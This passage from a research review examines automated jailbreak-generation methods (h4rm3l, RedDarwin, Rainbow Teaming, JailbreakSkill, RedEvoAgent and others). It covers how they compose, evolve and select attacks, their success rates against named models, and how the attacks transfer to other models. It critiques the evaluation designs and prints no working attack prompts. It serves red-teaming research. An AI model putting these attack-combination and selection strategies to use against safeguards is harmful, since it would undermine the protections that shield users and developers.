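Liu and colleagues report that some of the 500 strategies they generated, including syntactic decomposition, were absent from the seeds, and describe them as genuinely new. There are two reasons to be cautious about this claim. First, every new vector is a weighted combination of the seed vectors, which gives only a new position among them. The model has to put that position into words, and may well draw on attacks from its training data to do so. Second, a strategy missing from the 100 seeds can already be known elsewhere. DrAttack, a 2024 method among the 47 that RedDarwin starts from, already decomposed and reconstructed prompts, and syntactic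 decomposition sounds related, judging only by its name.

Their other tests suggest that the variety depends heavily on the seeds. The average embedding distance between strategies was 0.50 for STAR, 0.35 for the seeds, and 0.16 when the same model was simply asked for strategies. With 20 seeds instead of 100, STAR's average dropped to 0.18, hardly better than asking. Yet the ASR on Llama 2 7B stayed between 76% and 79% with 20, 50 or 100 seeds, so more varied strategies didn't make the attacks more successful in this test. When Liu and colleagues improved STAR's strategies with a mutation-based search, the ASR rose but the variety fell, so there was still a trade-off between the two.

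### Attacks as functions

A description such as "put the request inside a fiction" leaves a lot to the model that carries it out. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *h4rm3l*, remove much of that vagueness by writing attacks in a small programming language. Each primitive is a function that takes text and returns text, and an attack is a chain of them. Because the attack *p* is separate from the request *x*, it has a success rate of its own:

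ASR(*p*) = E[*H*(*x*, *LM*(*p*(*x*)))]

The average is over harmful requests. *LM* gives the target's response to the prompt *p*(*x*), and *H* is 1 if the judge finds that response harmful and 0 otherwise.

Any primitive can follow any other, since each takes text and outputs text, but their order changes what the chatbot receives. In the soup example, a program could put the question in a play and then change the alphabet of the whole script, or it could change the alphabet of the question alone and then put the result in a readable play.

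To find new chains, the search gives a language model fifteen existing programs and has it write twenty more, so a new program may combine parts of up to fifteen others. The search tests each new program on five harmful requests and adds it to the pool if it scores above the pool's average. With only five requests, a program with a true success rate of 40% succeeds on at least four about 9% of the time, so a batch of twenty such programs would usually include one or two that look at least twice as good as they are. Doumbouya and colleagues accept the lower accuracy to keep the search fast.

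The language also has a general primitive that accepts arbitrary Python code, so in principle the model can write transformations that nobody has listed. But the attacks were significantly less successful when Doumbouya and colleagues expressed the examples with only this primitive and a general template for role play, rather than with the full set of named primitives. The model could have rebuilt the missing techniques in code, but it evidently did better when people had already divided the problem into useful parts.

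### From functions to procedures

A chain of text functions finishes running before the target responds, so it can't react to a refusal as some of RedDarwin's skills can. RedDarwin's 47 starting skills include h4rm3l and LASH. Ma and colleagues reconstructed each skill from its published description and any available code, then gave them all a common interface.

An agent, which is a language model that can write and run code, starts with two skills and looks for parts that could work together. Often one skill supplies a way to represent the request and recover it later, and the other supplies the conversation around it, a search method, or the form that the response must take. The agent writes the combined attack, runs it against the development targets, reads the full record of successes and failures, and revises the code. In one case the targets complied with the early stages of a combined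 attack but refused at the last one, so the agent redesigned the ending.

Compatibility is thus partly determined by experiment, which improves on asking a model whether two strategies suit each other. But this also makes a hybrid's success harder to interpret, because some of its strength may come from tuning during development. A development history took seven hours and 156 model requests on average.

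RedDarwin keeps a candidate *s̃* only if

*R*(*s̃*) > *R*_ref(*s̃*)

where *R* is the average ASR across four development targets. The reference *R*_ref comes from the parents for a combination, from the original skill for a revision, and from related skills for a discovery. A rejected candidate can still be useful. One combination scored far below its stronger parent and failed the test, but the agent reused its way of representing requests in two later combinations.

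New material can enter through revision and combination as well as discovery. When the agent revised h4rm3l, for example, it added operators that the original language lacked. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that JailbreakSkill, another 2026 system, also refines, combines and discovers executable skills. They say the difference is that JailbreakSkill evolves procedures for rewriting prompts, while RedDarwin also lets the agent change the search, the conversation and the order of the steps.

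### Why a weak attack can be a good parent

With 47 skills there are 1,081 possible pairs, and developing them all would take far too long. An obvious shortcut is to combine the most successful attacks. Doumbouya and colleagues compared choosing examples for h4rm3l at random, by each example's own ASR, and by the ASR of the programs it had helped to produce. Both ASR-based methods beat random choice. Ma and colleagues adopted the third method for RedDarwin's combinations.

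For a skill *i* with evaluated offspring *C*ᵢ, the program draws a score θᵢ from a Beta distribution:

θᵢ ~ Beta(1 + Σ *R*(*c*), 1 + Σ (1 − *R*(*c*)))

Both sums run over the children *c* in *C*ᵢ. A Beta distribution covers numbers from 0 to 1, and Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each child adds its success rate to *a* and its failure rate to *b*. A skill without children has Beta(1, 1), which makes every score equally likely.

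These invented numbers show how the rule treats three skills:

| Skill | Its own ASR | ASRs of its offspring | Distribution | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | Beta(2, 4) | 0.33 |
| Weak | 10% | 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 |
| Untried | 50% | none | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |

For the weak skill, the offspring's success rates add up to 3 and their failure rates to 1, which gives Beta(1 + 3, 1 + 1). The formula does not use the skill's own ASR of 10%. If the program draws one score for each skill and prefers the higher, the weak skill beats the strong one about 90% of the time. The untried skill beats the strong one two-thirds of the time and the weak one a third of the time, so it can still be selected. As a skill has more offspring, its distribution narrows and chance affects the choice less.

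A weak attack can have strong offspring if one of its parts is good and another makes it fail. Suppose a program is very good at tracking what the restaurant's chatbot has already revealed, but always asks in a way that gets refused, so it gets no information about the soup. Recombination could keep the tracking and replace the way of asking with a better one, which would make the tracking useful.

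The rule has a weakness, however, because every child counts equally for both parents. The weak skill in the table might have contributed nothing and had a very good partner four times. Only pairings with other partners would reveal this, and RedDarwin made few of them. It developed 15 combinations over five rounds, which gives 30 places for parents. In the lineage that Ma and colleagues publish, 13 of the 47 initial methods filled 28 of these places, and the rejected candidate filled the other two. The remaining 34 methods were never combined. h4rm3l was a parent seven times, perhaps because it was designed for combining. The run shows that the rule can be used, but it is too small to show which mechanisms make good partners in general.

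### What can come in from outside

The methods differ most in what they let into the mixture.

| Method | What a new attack inherits | What decides whether the parts fit | What can enter from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | Descriptions of tactics | The attacker, as it rewrites | Tactics mined from further conversations; the attacker's own additions |
| MAD-MAX | Two strategies, then material from two earlier prompts | A selecting model, then the judge | Strategies that people add to the library |
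| LASH | Parts of up to three seeds, in weighted proportions | The composing model, then the judge | Prompts from other attacks; the composing model's additions |
| Mitra's search | Labels | Templates that accept every combination | Nothing, unless someone extends the lists |
| STAR | A random blend of all the seed vectors | No separate check | Whatever the model writes when steered |
| h4rm3l | Functions and their settings | The model that writes the program, then a test on five requests | Functions written in new code |
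| RedDarwin | Parts of two procedures | The agent, through repeated trials | New code; skills with no prescribed parent |

In every open method, the outside material comes from a person or a language model. Combining may create a need for it, for instance when RedDarwin's agent has to write new code to make two old mechanisms work together. But language models are trained on much of the published literature on jailbreaks, so a function that is new to h4rm3l's library may be a known trick that nobody had added yet.

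The rules for keeping candidates don't separate these cases. h4rm3l keeps a program that scores above the pool's average, and RedDarwin keeps a skill that outscores its reference. Neither rule depends on why the attack succeeds. A library can therefore grow for a long time by collecting better versions of the same few techniques. An attack that works for a new reason but scores slightly below its parents would fail the test.

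## Does crossing categories make the search more successful?

A search that crosses categories usually differs in other ways from the search it is compared with. It may make more attempts, use a stronger model to write the attacks, or start from better material, and any of these can raise the ASR on its own. A fair test would change only the source of the material. The closest test to this dates from 2024 and used models that are now old. The larger gains reported in 2026 come from comparisons that changed several things at once.

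### Staying in the same cell

Samvelyan and colleagues found that Rainbow Teaming outperformed two reduced versions of itself on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. "Same Cell Mutations" rewrites a parent prompt from the archive but always keeps its risk category and attack style. "No Stepping Stones" writes each new prompt from scratch for a risk category and then rewrites it for an attack style, which is how the full method fills its archive at the start.

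Only the comparison with Same Cell Mutations tests the effect of crossing categories, because No Stepping Stones removes reuse altogether. Both versions use the same attacker and judge, so a better attacker can't explain the difference, but two side effects might explain part of it. The full method writes prompts more often for cells that lack a good one. If every child has to stay in its parent's cell and the program draws parents uniformly, the search spends as much effort on solved cells as on unsolved ones. The filter against near copies may also reject more candidates in Same Cell Mutations, because a model will probably change less of the text when it rewrites a prompt for the labels the prompt already has.

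It is also unclear which kind of crossing helps. In a ten-by-ten grid, 81 of the 99 other cells differ from the parent's cell in both risk category and style, nine differ only in risk category, and nine differ only in style. Most moves therefore probably change both, and Same Cell Mutations removes every kind of crossing at once. The whole advantage could come from aiming working techniques at new harms.

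Another result makes that plausible. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned off the filter against near-duplicates, the ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts in an archive share, also rose from 0.42 to 0.79. They attribute this to the search reusing highly effective prompts in several cells. A prompt can evidently cross categories almost unchanged and still work, which raises the ASR without adding anything new.

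Their trivia experiment searched for questions that a small model gets wrong. The search filled 97% of the grid and reached a mean fitness of 0.91 when it used stored questions as parents, compared with 90% and 0.79 when it didn't. This supports building on earlier finds, but the experiment didn't test whether the parent should come from another category.

Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, which refines one prompt at a time, on 100 specific harmful requests. The same model wrote the prompts for both. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 requests and PAIR on 11 according to Llama Guard, but on only 7 and 1 according to a different classifier. However, Rainbow Teaming had a list of attack styles with worked examples, so its lead may be due to the list rather than to moving between styles.

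### What RedDarwin's combinations gained

RedDarwin combines whole attack procedures, so its results are more directly relevant to hybrids. Ma and colleagues tried 72 candidate skills and kept 65. They scored each candidate against four development targets, using 50 goals from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

| Operator | Candidates | Mean ASR | Mean ASR of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
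| Revision | 47 | 47.3% | 18.8% (original skill) |
| Combination | 15 | 84.0% | 73.3% (stronger parent) |
| Discovery | 10 | 83.2% | No prescribed parent |

Combinations did far better than revisions, but most of the gap existed before anything was combined, because the stronger parents already averaged 73.3%. These parents were revised skills, which makes the comparison fairer, because measuring combinations against the original methods would also have credited them with the 28.5 points that revision alone added on average. Discoveries scored almost as well as combinations, although the agent that wrote them could see the existing skills and may have borrowed from them.

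The published average gain of 10.7 points over the stronger parent covers all 15 combinations, including the two that Ma and colleagues rejected, which scored 6.5 and 24 points below their stronger parents. Excluding those two raises the average gain to 14.7 points.

The combinations helped mainly on the one target, out of four, where their parents usually failed. On that target, the average success rate rose from 27.2% for the stronger parents to 61.9% for the combinations. Across the other three, it rose by only 2.7 points, and on one of them it fell. These three left little room for improvement because the stronger parents already succeeded about 89% of the time.

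### Could chance or selection explain it?

With 50 goals and four targets, each skill's score rests on 200 trials. A success rate *p* measured on *n* independent trials has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error is 2.6 percentage points for a rate of 84% and 3.1 for a rate of 73.3%. The standard error of the difference is √(2.6² + 3.1²), or about 4.1 points, so a combination at these rates would have to exceed its parent's rate by about 8 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. When the calculation is repeated with each combination's own rates, five of the 13 retained combinations fall within the range of chance, one of them only just.

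The average gain of 10.7 points over all 15 is more reliable. The individual gains have a standard deviation of about 14.6 points, so the average has a standard error of about 3.8 points and is nearly three times that size. However, this calculation assumes the gains are independent, and they are not fully independent because every target was given the same 50 goals and some parents appear several times.

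Selection is a more serious problem than sampling error. Suppose an agent writes ten versions of an attack, each with a true success rate of 80%. If it measures each on 200 trials and keeps the best, that version will score about 84% on average. The extra four points are luck and would disappear on new goals. RedDarwin's agent also repairs its attacks after each failure, so some improvements may be real but specific to those 50 goals. Ma and colleagues use the same goals to decide which skills to keep. The parents' scores are inflated in the same way, which cancels part of the bias when a combination is compared with its parents, but the combination has gone through another round of development.

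*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how selection can mislead. The system revises a page of written advice for an attacker and keeps a revision only if it improves the score on separate validation cases. In one setting, an accepted revision raised the harm score on 20 validation cases from 18.5 to 28.1, while the score on the 148 test cases fell from 28.8 to 20.8. The researchers suspect that the new advice focused on two tools that happened to suit the validation cases.

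The extra round of development is another reason to doubt that combining caused the improvement. Ma and colleagues found that repeatedly revising a single skill could keep raising its score after the first success. A stronger parent might therefore have gained several points from another revision alone. The published comparison doesn't include that control.

### Two attacks in turn

A hybrid should also beat the simpler plan of trying one parent and then the other. If the parents succeed at rates *a* and *b* on a target, and their successes are independent across goals, the chance that at least one succeeds is

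1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Applying this to RedDarwin's published rates, one target at a time, gives an average of 79.6% for the 15 pairs of parents. The combinations averaged 84.0%, so their lead shrinks from 10.7 points to 4.4, and seven of the 15 do worse than their parents would if run in turn. This probably overestimates the parents' success, because when one attack fails on a goal, the other is likely to fail too. The real lead may well be between 4.4 and 10.7 points. It would also depend on how often each skill queries the target, since some send one prompt and others run a search or a long conversation.

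Ma and colleagues did fix the number of queries in a smaller experiment. They gave a coding agent ten queries to the target for each of 20 goals and varied the skills it could use. The agent succeeded on 25% of the goals with no skills, 50% with the 47 original skills, and 75% with the full library. However, the full library includes revised and newly discovered skills as well as combinations, and the difference between 50% and 75% is only five goals.

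### Thirty attempts instead of ten

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger rise. Its system starts with 16 skills, most of which have a language model rewrite a request in a particular style. The system tries each request up to ten times, using a different skill each time. It then groups the unsolved requests by risk category, diagnoses the failures, and writes new skills by refining an existing one, combining several, or discovering a new procedure. It tries each unsolved request up to 20 more times with these evolved skills. Across five targets, the mean ASR on AdvBench was 56.7% before this second stage and 74.2% after it. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, it was 54.5% before and 67.9% after.

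The lower figures count successes within ten attempts and the higher ones within thirty. Wen and colleagues also ran four older methods with both limits. The table gives averages over the same five targets on AdvBench. The last column leaves out the target on which JailbreakSkill improved most.

| Method | ASR within 10 attempts | ASR within 30 attempts | Gain in points | Gain on the other four targets |
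|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 33.2% | 46.5% | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| TAP | 62.8% | 75.1% | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% | 57.5% | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5% | 52.5% | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% | 74.2% | 17.5 | 9.8 |

The older methods gained 17 points on average from the larger budget, almost as much as JailbreakSkill. Some of them refine their prompts or collect strategies as they go, so the gain doesn't come from repetition alone, but it shows how much a larger budget can add without JailbreakSkill's evolution step. Averaged over four of the five targets, every older method gained more than JailbreakSkill, though this doesn't hold for each target separately. JailbreakSkill's high starting point doesn't fully explain its smaller gain, because TAP's average on those four targets started higher and still rose more.

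On the remaining target, however, JailbreakSkill rose from 13.9% to 62.5%, a gain of 48.6 points, while the other methods gained between 9 and 16 points. Evolution probably contributed something on this target that more attempts alone would not have. As with RedDarwin, most of the benefit came from a single target that had resisted the earlier attacks.

A cleaner control would have used all thirty attempts on the original 16 skills. One partial substitute is a test in which Wen and colleagues tried every original skill once on every request, across eight targets and both collections. At least one skill succeeded in 72.6% of cases. The ten-attempt search had already reached about 70%, so the skills it had not tried would have added little. Repeating the same skills might have added more, because 11 of the 16 use a language model to do the rewriting and can produce a different prompt each time.

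Combining skills may not be the main reason for the improvement, even if the evolved skills are. The 17.5 points include successes from all three ways of making a new skill, as well as from skills evolved for one risk category and reused on another, which the system tries before it writes anything new. A stronger attacker may also have helped, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 designed the new skills, while the original ones came from published methods and similar sources.

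The rule for keeping a skill is also lenient. A new skill stays if it solves at least one previously unsolved request. A skill with only a 1% chance of solving each of 100 such requests would still pass about 63% of the time.

### Choosing an attack is not combining attacks

A search can do much better just by choosing which attack to try first. JailbreakSkill ranks its original skills separately for each risk category *r*, using a score known as an upper confidence bound:

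UCB = *z̄* + 0.45 √(log *N* / *n*)

Here *z̄* is the skill's average judge score in that category, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the skill there, and *N* is the number of attempts with all skills in the category. The second term is larger for skills with few trials, which keeps the search from narrowing too soon to a skill that scored well early.

Wen and colleagues compared this ranking with a random order, using the same 16 skills and the same limit of ten attempts. On AdvBench, the ASR was 72.0% with the ranking and 63.9% without it. On HarmBench, it was 68.1% with the ranking and 60.7% without it. The ranking also reduced the average number of target calls on AdvBench from 5.98 to 4.14. Better selection therefore raised the ASR by seven or eight points without any new or combined attacks.

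Comparing the learned mixtures in *Adaptive Instruction Composition* with WildTeaming's random ones helps in deciding how to search for mixtures. But both methods combine components, so the comparison can't show whether a mixture is better than one good component.

RedEvoAgent raises the same problem with attacks on agents that can use tools and change files. Its attacker has seven jailbreak tools and can apply one to the output of another. Zhang and colleagues let it run for up to 20 steps per case, with or without the evolved page of advice. In one setting, the advice raised the attack success rate from 77.5% to 93.2% on 280 test cases and reduced the average number of tool calls from 3.0 to 1.8. It gave the best results in all eight settings. These results are more reliable than a development score because they come from separate test cases.

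The advice seems to mainly improve selection, since cases averaged only 0.8 to 2.6 tool calls, depending on the setting. In the two settings with an average below one, fewer than half the cases can have involved two or more calls, so success there can't usually have come from combining tools.

The researchers also removed parts of the system in the setting where the full version reached an ASR of 93.2%. The ASR fell to 76.9% without the profile of how well each tool works by itself, and to 85.0% without the records of past attacks, which show how the attacker used the tools in sequence. Knowledge of the individual tools therefore mattered more than the records. The records may have helped the attacker combine tools, but the attacker could equally have used them to learn which tool to try next after a failure.

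Zhang and colleagues argue that combining tools is necessary because no single tool works against every target. That is a good reason to have several tools, but an attacker could use them one at a time. In the same setting, the best single tool reached 91.8%, 1.4 points below the full system, a difference well within sampling error. A version of RedEvoAgent that could switch between tools but not combine them would directly test whether combining them is necessary.

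### What the comparisons isolate

| Comparison | What changes apart from crossing or combining |
|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming and Same Cell Mutations | The preference for weak cells; possibly how many candidates the filter rejects |
| RedDarwin's combinations and their stronger parents | Another round of development on the same goals; possibly the number of target calls |
| JailbreakSkill before and after evolution | Up to 20 more attempts; a stronger model designing skills; refinement and discovery |
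| JailbreakSkill's ranking and a random order | Only selection changes; neither side combines skills |
| RedEvoAgent with and without its advice | Selection and sequencing of tools; both sides can combine them |

Same Cell Mutations comes closest to isolating the effect of crossing categories. It supports the modest claim that moving prompts between cells helps a search fill a grid of known harms and styles, at least on a model from 2023. The evidence that hybrids outperform their parents is weaker, but the gains on resistant targets are large enough to justify a proper test. That test would develop the stronger parent further, with as much effort as went into the hybrid, allow both the same number of calls to the target, and score them on goals that were not used to develop either one.

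## Do hybrid attacks work on models they were not developed against?

Hybrid attacks often work on new models, though usually less well than on the models they were developed against. It is harder to tell whether they work because they mix categories, since a strong attack tends to work on other models whatever it consists of, and recombination is only one way to make an attack strong. Whether a hybrid works on a new model also depends on what the tester carries over from the old one.

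### Prompts, procedures and techniques

A tester can carry an attack over to a new model as a fixed prompt, a procedure or a technique. A fixed prompt is the exact text that worked on the old model. A procedure is the program that wrote the text, and rerunning it may produce a different prompt and adjust it to the new model's responses. A technique is only the idea, and the tester writes a new attack around it.

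Suppose a tester got one restaurant's chatbot to reveal the ingredients of its soup by asking for a scene from a play, and now wants to test another restaurant's chatbot. Sending the same request tests the fixed prompt. Running the program that wrote the request, and letting it try again after a refusal, tests the procedure. Writing a new request for a radio drama about the second restaurant's stew tests the technique.

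These tests can give different results for what looks like the same attack. Blocking the wording of the scene may not stop the radio drama. A procedure that queries the new model is partly developed against that model, so its success is weaker evidence that the two models share a weakness. A rewritten technique may succeed because the person who rewrote it was skilled.

### Fixed prompts

The early evidence comes from Rainbow Teaming, which tested models that are now old. Samvelyan and colleagues sent the prompts from each of four target models' finished archives, unchanged, to the other three models and to GPT-4o. They counted a prompt as successful if Llama Guard classified at least one of four responses as unsafe.

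| Target used for the search | ASR on Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, the prompts were about half as successful on a new model as on the original target. Prompts developed against the two Llama models, which were harder to attack, averaged 62% success on other models, while those developed against Mistral and Vicuna averaged 30%. Although Vicuna is derived from Llama 2, prompts developed against Vicuna succeeded only 3% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 93% on the unrelated Mistral.

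Each of these prompts had a single parent, so the table shows how well fixed text transfers in general rather than how well hybrids transfer. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) comes closer to testing hybrids. The researchers used a genetic algorithm to evolve persona descriptions against GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, then applied the same descriptions to three other models from 2024. They also combined the personas with PAP, an older method that rewrites a request persuasively. Across the models, the combination raised the ASR by 10–30% over PAP alone.

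They conclude that the personas exploit weaknesses that many models share. However, they measure the combined attack's gain over PAP alone but not over the persona alone. The persona evolved on GPT-4o mini halved refusals on one of the new models when added to a benchmark's existing attacks, so it might have done nearly as well without PAP.

### Procedures on three unseen models

Ma and colleagues tested whether RedDarwin's attack programs still work on new goals and new models. They froze the library and ran 16 skills on 50 goals from StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests. The targets were the four models used in development and three others: GLM-5.3 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiniMax M3. Each skill kept its code and settings but could write different text for each target, so the results are not evidence that a fixed prompt would transfer.

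The averages below come from the published rates for each skill.

| Group | Number of skills | Development goals and targets | New goals, development targets | New goals, unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original methods | 5 | 50.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| Revisions | 5 | 85.1% | 78.9% | 66.1% |
| Combinations | 3 | 97.7% | 95.2% | 71.6% |
| Discoveries | 3 | 97.2% | 85.0% | 55.1% |

The combinations lost only 2.5 points on the new goals, which makes it less likely that the agent had tuned them to the 50 development goals. They lost another 24 points on the unseen models, where the original methods lost less than two. This suggests that the unseen models are not much harder to attack in general and that the combinations had partly adapted to the models they were developed against.

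That inference depends heavily on LASH, one of the five original methods. LASH averaged 71.3% on the unseen models, while the other four averaged 29.0%, down from 38.0% on the development targets. The unseen models may therefore be somewhat harder to attack with most methods.

LASH is also a hybrid, since it mixes prompts from existing attacks, and it did about as well on the unseen models as RedDarwin's combinations. This counts in favour of hybrids, but LASH also searches for a suitable mixture on every new target, and that search may explain its success as much as the mixing does.

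The combinations' lead over the revisions is also fragile. Ma and colleagues chose skills by development score, taking the best five revisions but only the best three combinations. The best three revisions averaged 72.7% on the unseen models, about one percentage point more than the combinations. On one of those models, the combinations scored 47%, the original methods 46%, and the discoveries only 23%.

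Comparing each combination with its own stronger parent is more informative. On average, the three combinations beat their stronger parents by 15.7 points in development, 12.7 points on the new goals and 10.0 points on the unseen models. Most of the advantage therefore remained on the unseen models, but it was uneven. Two combinations beat their stronger parents there by 20 and 22 points, while the third did 12 points worse than its stronger parent. All three shared one skill, which was the stronger parent of the two successful combinations and the weaker parent of the third. Three combinations this closely related can't show how hybrids generally behave.

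A skill's development score was a poor guide to how well it transferred. Among the 11 evolved skills, the rank correlation between average ASR in development and on the unseen models was only about 0.1, which is almost no relation. One discovery scored 96.5% in development but 12% on one unseen model. A revision that scored 78% in development reached 84% on that same model, the best result of any skill. Eight of the 11 skills scored above 90% in development, so the differences between them were small. Even so, the reversals support the decision to keep many procedures instead of only the top few.

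### An agent with ten attempts

In a separate test, Ma and colleagues gave a coding agent the whole library and up to ten calls to the target for each of 50 goals. The agent could choose among the skills, change their code and use the target's responses to plan its next attempt. It succeeded on 100% of the goals with GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Sol and Sonnet, it had a higher success rate after one call than TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo or JailbreakSkill had after ten. The ten-call limit applied only to the target, and the systems differed substantially in how much they used other models.

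As in the smaller experiment with 20 goals, the library also contained skills that weren't hybrids, so these rates don't show how much the hybrids contributed. An average of 2.6 different skills succeeded per goal, which suggests that success seldom depended on one particular attack. Ma and colleagues caution that the result on Sol may partly reflect weaknesses it shares with GPT-5.6 Luna, a development target from the same family.

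Counting the best of ten attempts also gives the judge more chances to err. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts, and their results imply that it wrongly passed 5% to 9% of the responses they considered failures. If every failed attempt had an independent 5% chance of being passed by mistake, ten failures would produce at least one false pass about 40% of the time. The real figure is probably much lower, because a flat refusal is hard to mistake for compliance. Judge error can't plausibly explain the whole result on Sol, where the agent never needed more than four calls.

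### Known techniques in new wording

FAR.AI's test is mainly about techniques, because most of its 67 primitives are rewritten versions of public ones. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adapt a prompt to the target's responses. Every model faced the same two sets of attacks:

- The random pool had 1,000 composites. A program drew the augmentations, transformations and follow-ups at random.
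- The expert pool had 500 composites. One experienced red-teamer chose what to combine, based on what tends to work in practice.

Both pools covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, so neither could succeed by repeating a single strategy. The expert pool was not tuned to a particular model, although the red-teamer must have gained experience by attacking some models.

The goals covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber harm. Each domain had 72 goals. A composite counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) in at least one domain.

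Running every composite on every goal would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in stages. They tried each composite on eight goals per domain and kept it for any domain where it worked on at least half. The remaining composites had to meet the same threshold on 24 different goals before being tested on all 72. The early stages probably discarded few good attacks, because a composite with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

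The tests took place in June and July 2026.

| Model | Universal composites in the random pool | In the expert pool |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For each composite tested, the expert pool yielded 12 times as many universal attacks as the random pool on Grok and 26 times as many on Gemini. Both pools drew on the same primitives, so the difference came from how well they were chosen and arranged. Most universal composites from the random pool worked in only one risk category, while many more of the expert pool's worked in three or more.

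None of this helped on the two models with the strongest safeguards. The pools also yielded nothing on the preceding models from the same developers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Transfer between versions of Grok depended on the risk category. Ten expert composites were universal for biological harm on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so, in the other four domains. A change in safeguards can evidently stop a group of hybrids for one kind of harm and leave them effective for others.

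Some composites may still work despite the zeros. Finding none in a random sample of 1,000 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share of up to about 0.4%, which would be several hundred thousand working composites in a space of over a hundred million variants.

The scoring was also strict. In a check against 600 human labels, the automated judge missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At these error rates, a composite needs a true success rate of about 98% to have an expected ASR of 75%. The judge probably makes fewer mistakes when a response is plainly compliant, so the real requirement may be lower. Even so, the zeros are better evidence against attacks that nearly always work than against those that work half the time.

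### Which primitives carry over

Timm and colleagues also estimated each primitive's lift, which is the success rate of composites that include it minus the rate of those that don't. They used the random pool for the overall estimates because the primitives vary independently there. The five primitives that the expert favoured most relative to the random pool all had positive lift. Five that the expert left out had little or negative lift.

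When they separated the results by model and domain, the pattern was less uniform. They give three examples of primitives that consistently raised attack success across Grok, Gemini and the five domains, and three whose effect varied. These six examples don't show what share of the 67 primitives transfers, but they suggest that a hybrid may fail to transfer if it depends on a primitive that helps only on certain models.

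Lift can't show whether two primitives achieve something together. If each adds five points by itself and the pair adds ten, the composite is stronger but the mixing has contributed nothing extra. For primitives A and B, the extra contribution is

*I* = ASR(A and B) − ASR(A only) − ASR(B only) + ASR(neither)

If *I* stayed positive for a hybrid on new models, that would show that the benefit of the combination transfers, not just the benefit of its parts. The random pool could be used to calculate this for common pairs, but many pairs would appear too rarely for a reliable estimate.

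### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

At first sight, RedDarwin's 100% and FAR.AI's zero are hard to reconcile. Both are plausible, because the two tests measured different things.

| | Ma and colleagues | Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What had to succeed | Any of up to ten attempts at one goal | One composite on at least 75% of a domain's goals |
| Use of the target's responses | The agent could change its attack after each one | None; any follow-up was a fixed message |
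| Goals | General harmful requests | Mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks |
| Judge | One model, counting only the top score on a five-point scale | Three automated evaluators, all of which had to be satisfied |
| Earlier use of related models | A model from the same family was a development target | No tuning to a particular model |

The definition of success alone could produce the gap. Suppose each of ten attacks works on a different tenth of the goals. An agent that tries all ten will succeed on every goal, but each attack has an ASR of only 10% and is far from universal.

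The goals probably matter as well. Timm and colleagues chose domains where developers have put the most effort into safeguards, and a model may refuse a request about weapons but comply with a request in the same form about a milder harm. They also expected adaptive methods to do better, noting that fixed attacks tend to plateau against the most robust models. Neither test can separate these explanations. That would require RedDarwin's agent to attempt FAR.AI's goals, or FAR.AI's judge to score RedDarwin's skills one at a time with no changes between goals.

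### Strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer an explanation of transfer that doesn't depend on whether an attack is a hybrid. They applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The models all date from 2024 and are now old.

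A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. Angell and colleagues define a prompt's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest of the ten. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. Nearly one in five prompts received scores at both ends of the scale from the same model, so a test that samples one response can easily miss a prompt that works.

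They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they recorded a model's internal representation and found the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest. Let *G* be the set of all these neighbour pairs for one model and *G*′ the set for the other. The similarity is

|*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|

or the number of pairs the models share divided by the number that appear in either set. As a small example, take a prompt about soup and only three neighbours. If one model places it nearest to prompts about bread, stew and salad, and the other nearest to bread, stew and the weather, they share two of four neighbours, which gives 0.5. Harmless prompts keep the models' refusals from affecting the measure.

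For every pair of models, Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. They measured this as the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than a prompt that failed on the second. Strength always predicted success well when the models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This measure only ranks prompts, so a high value doesn't mean that most attacks transfer.

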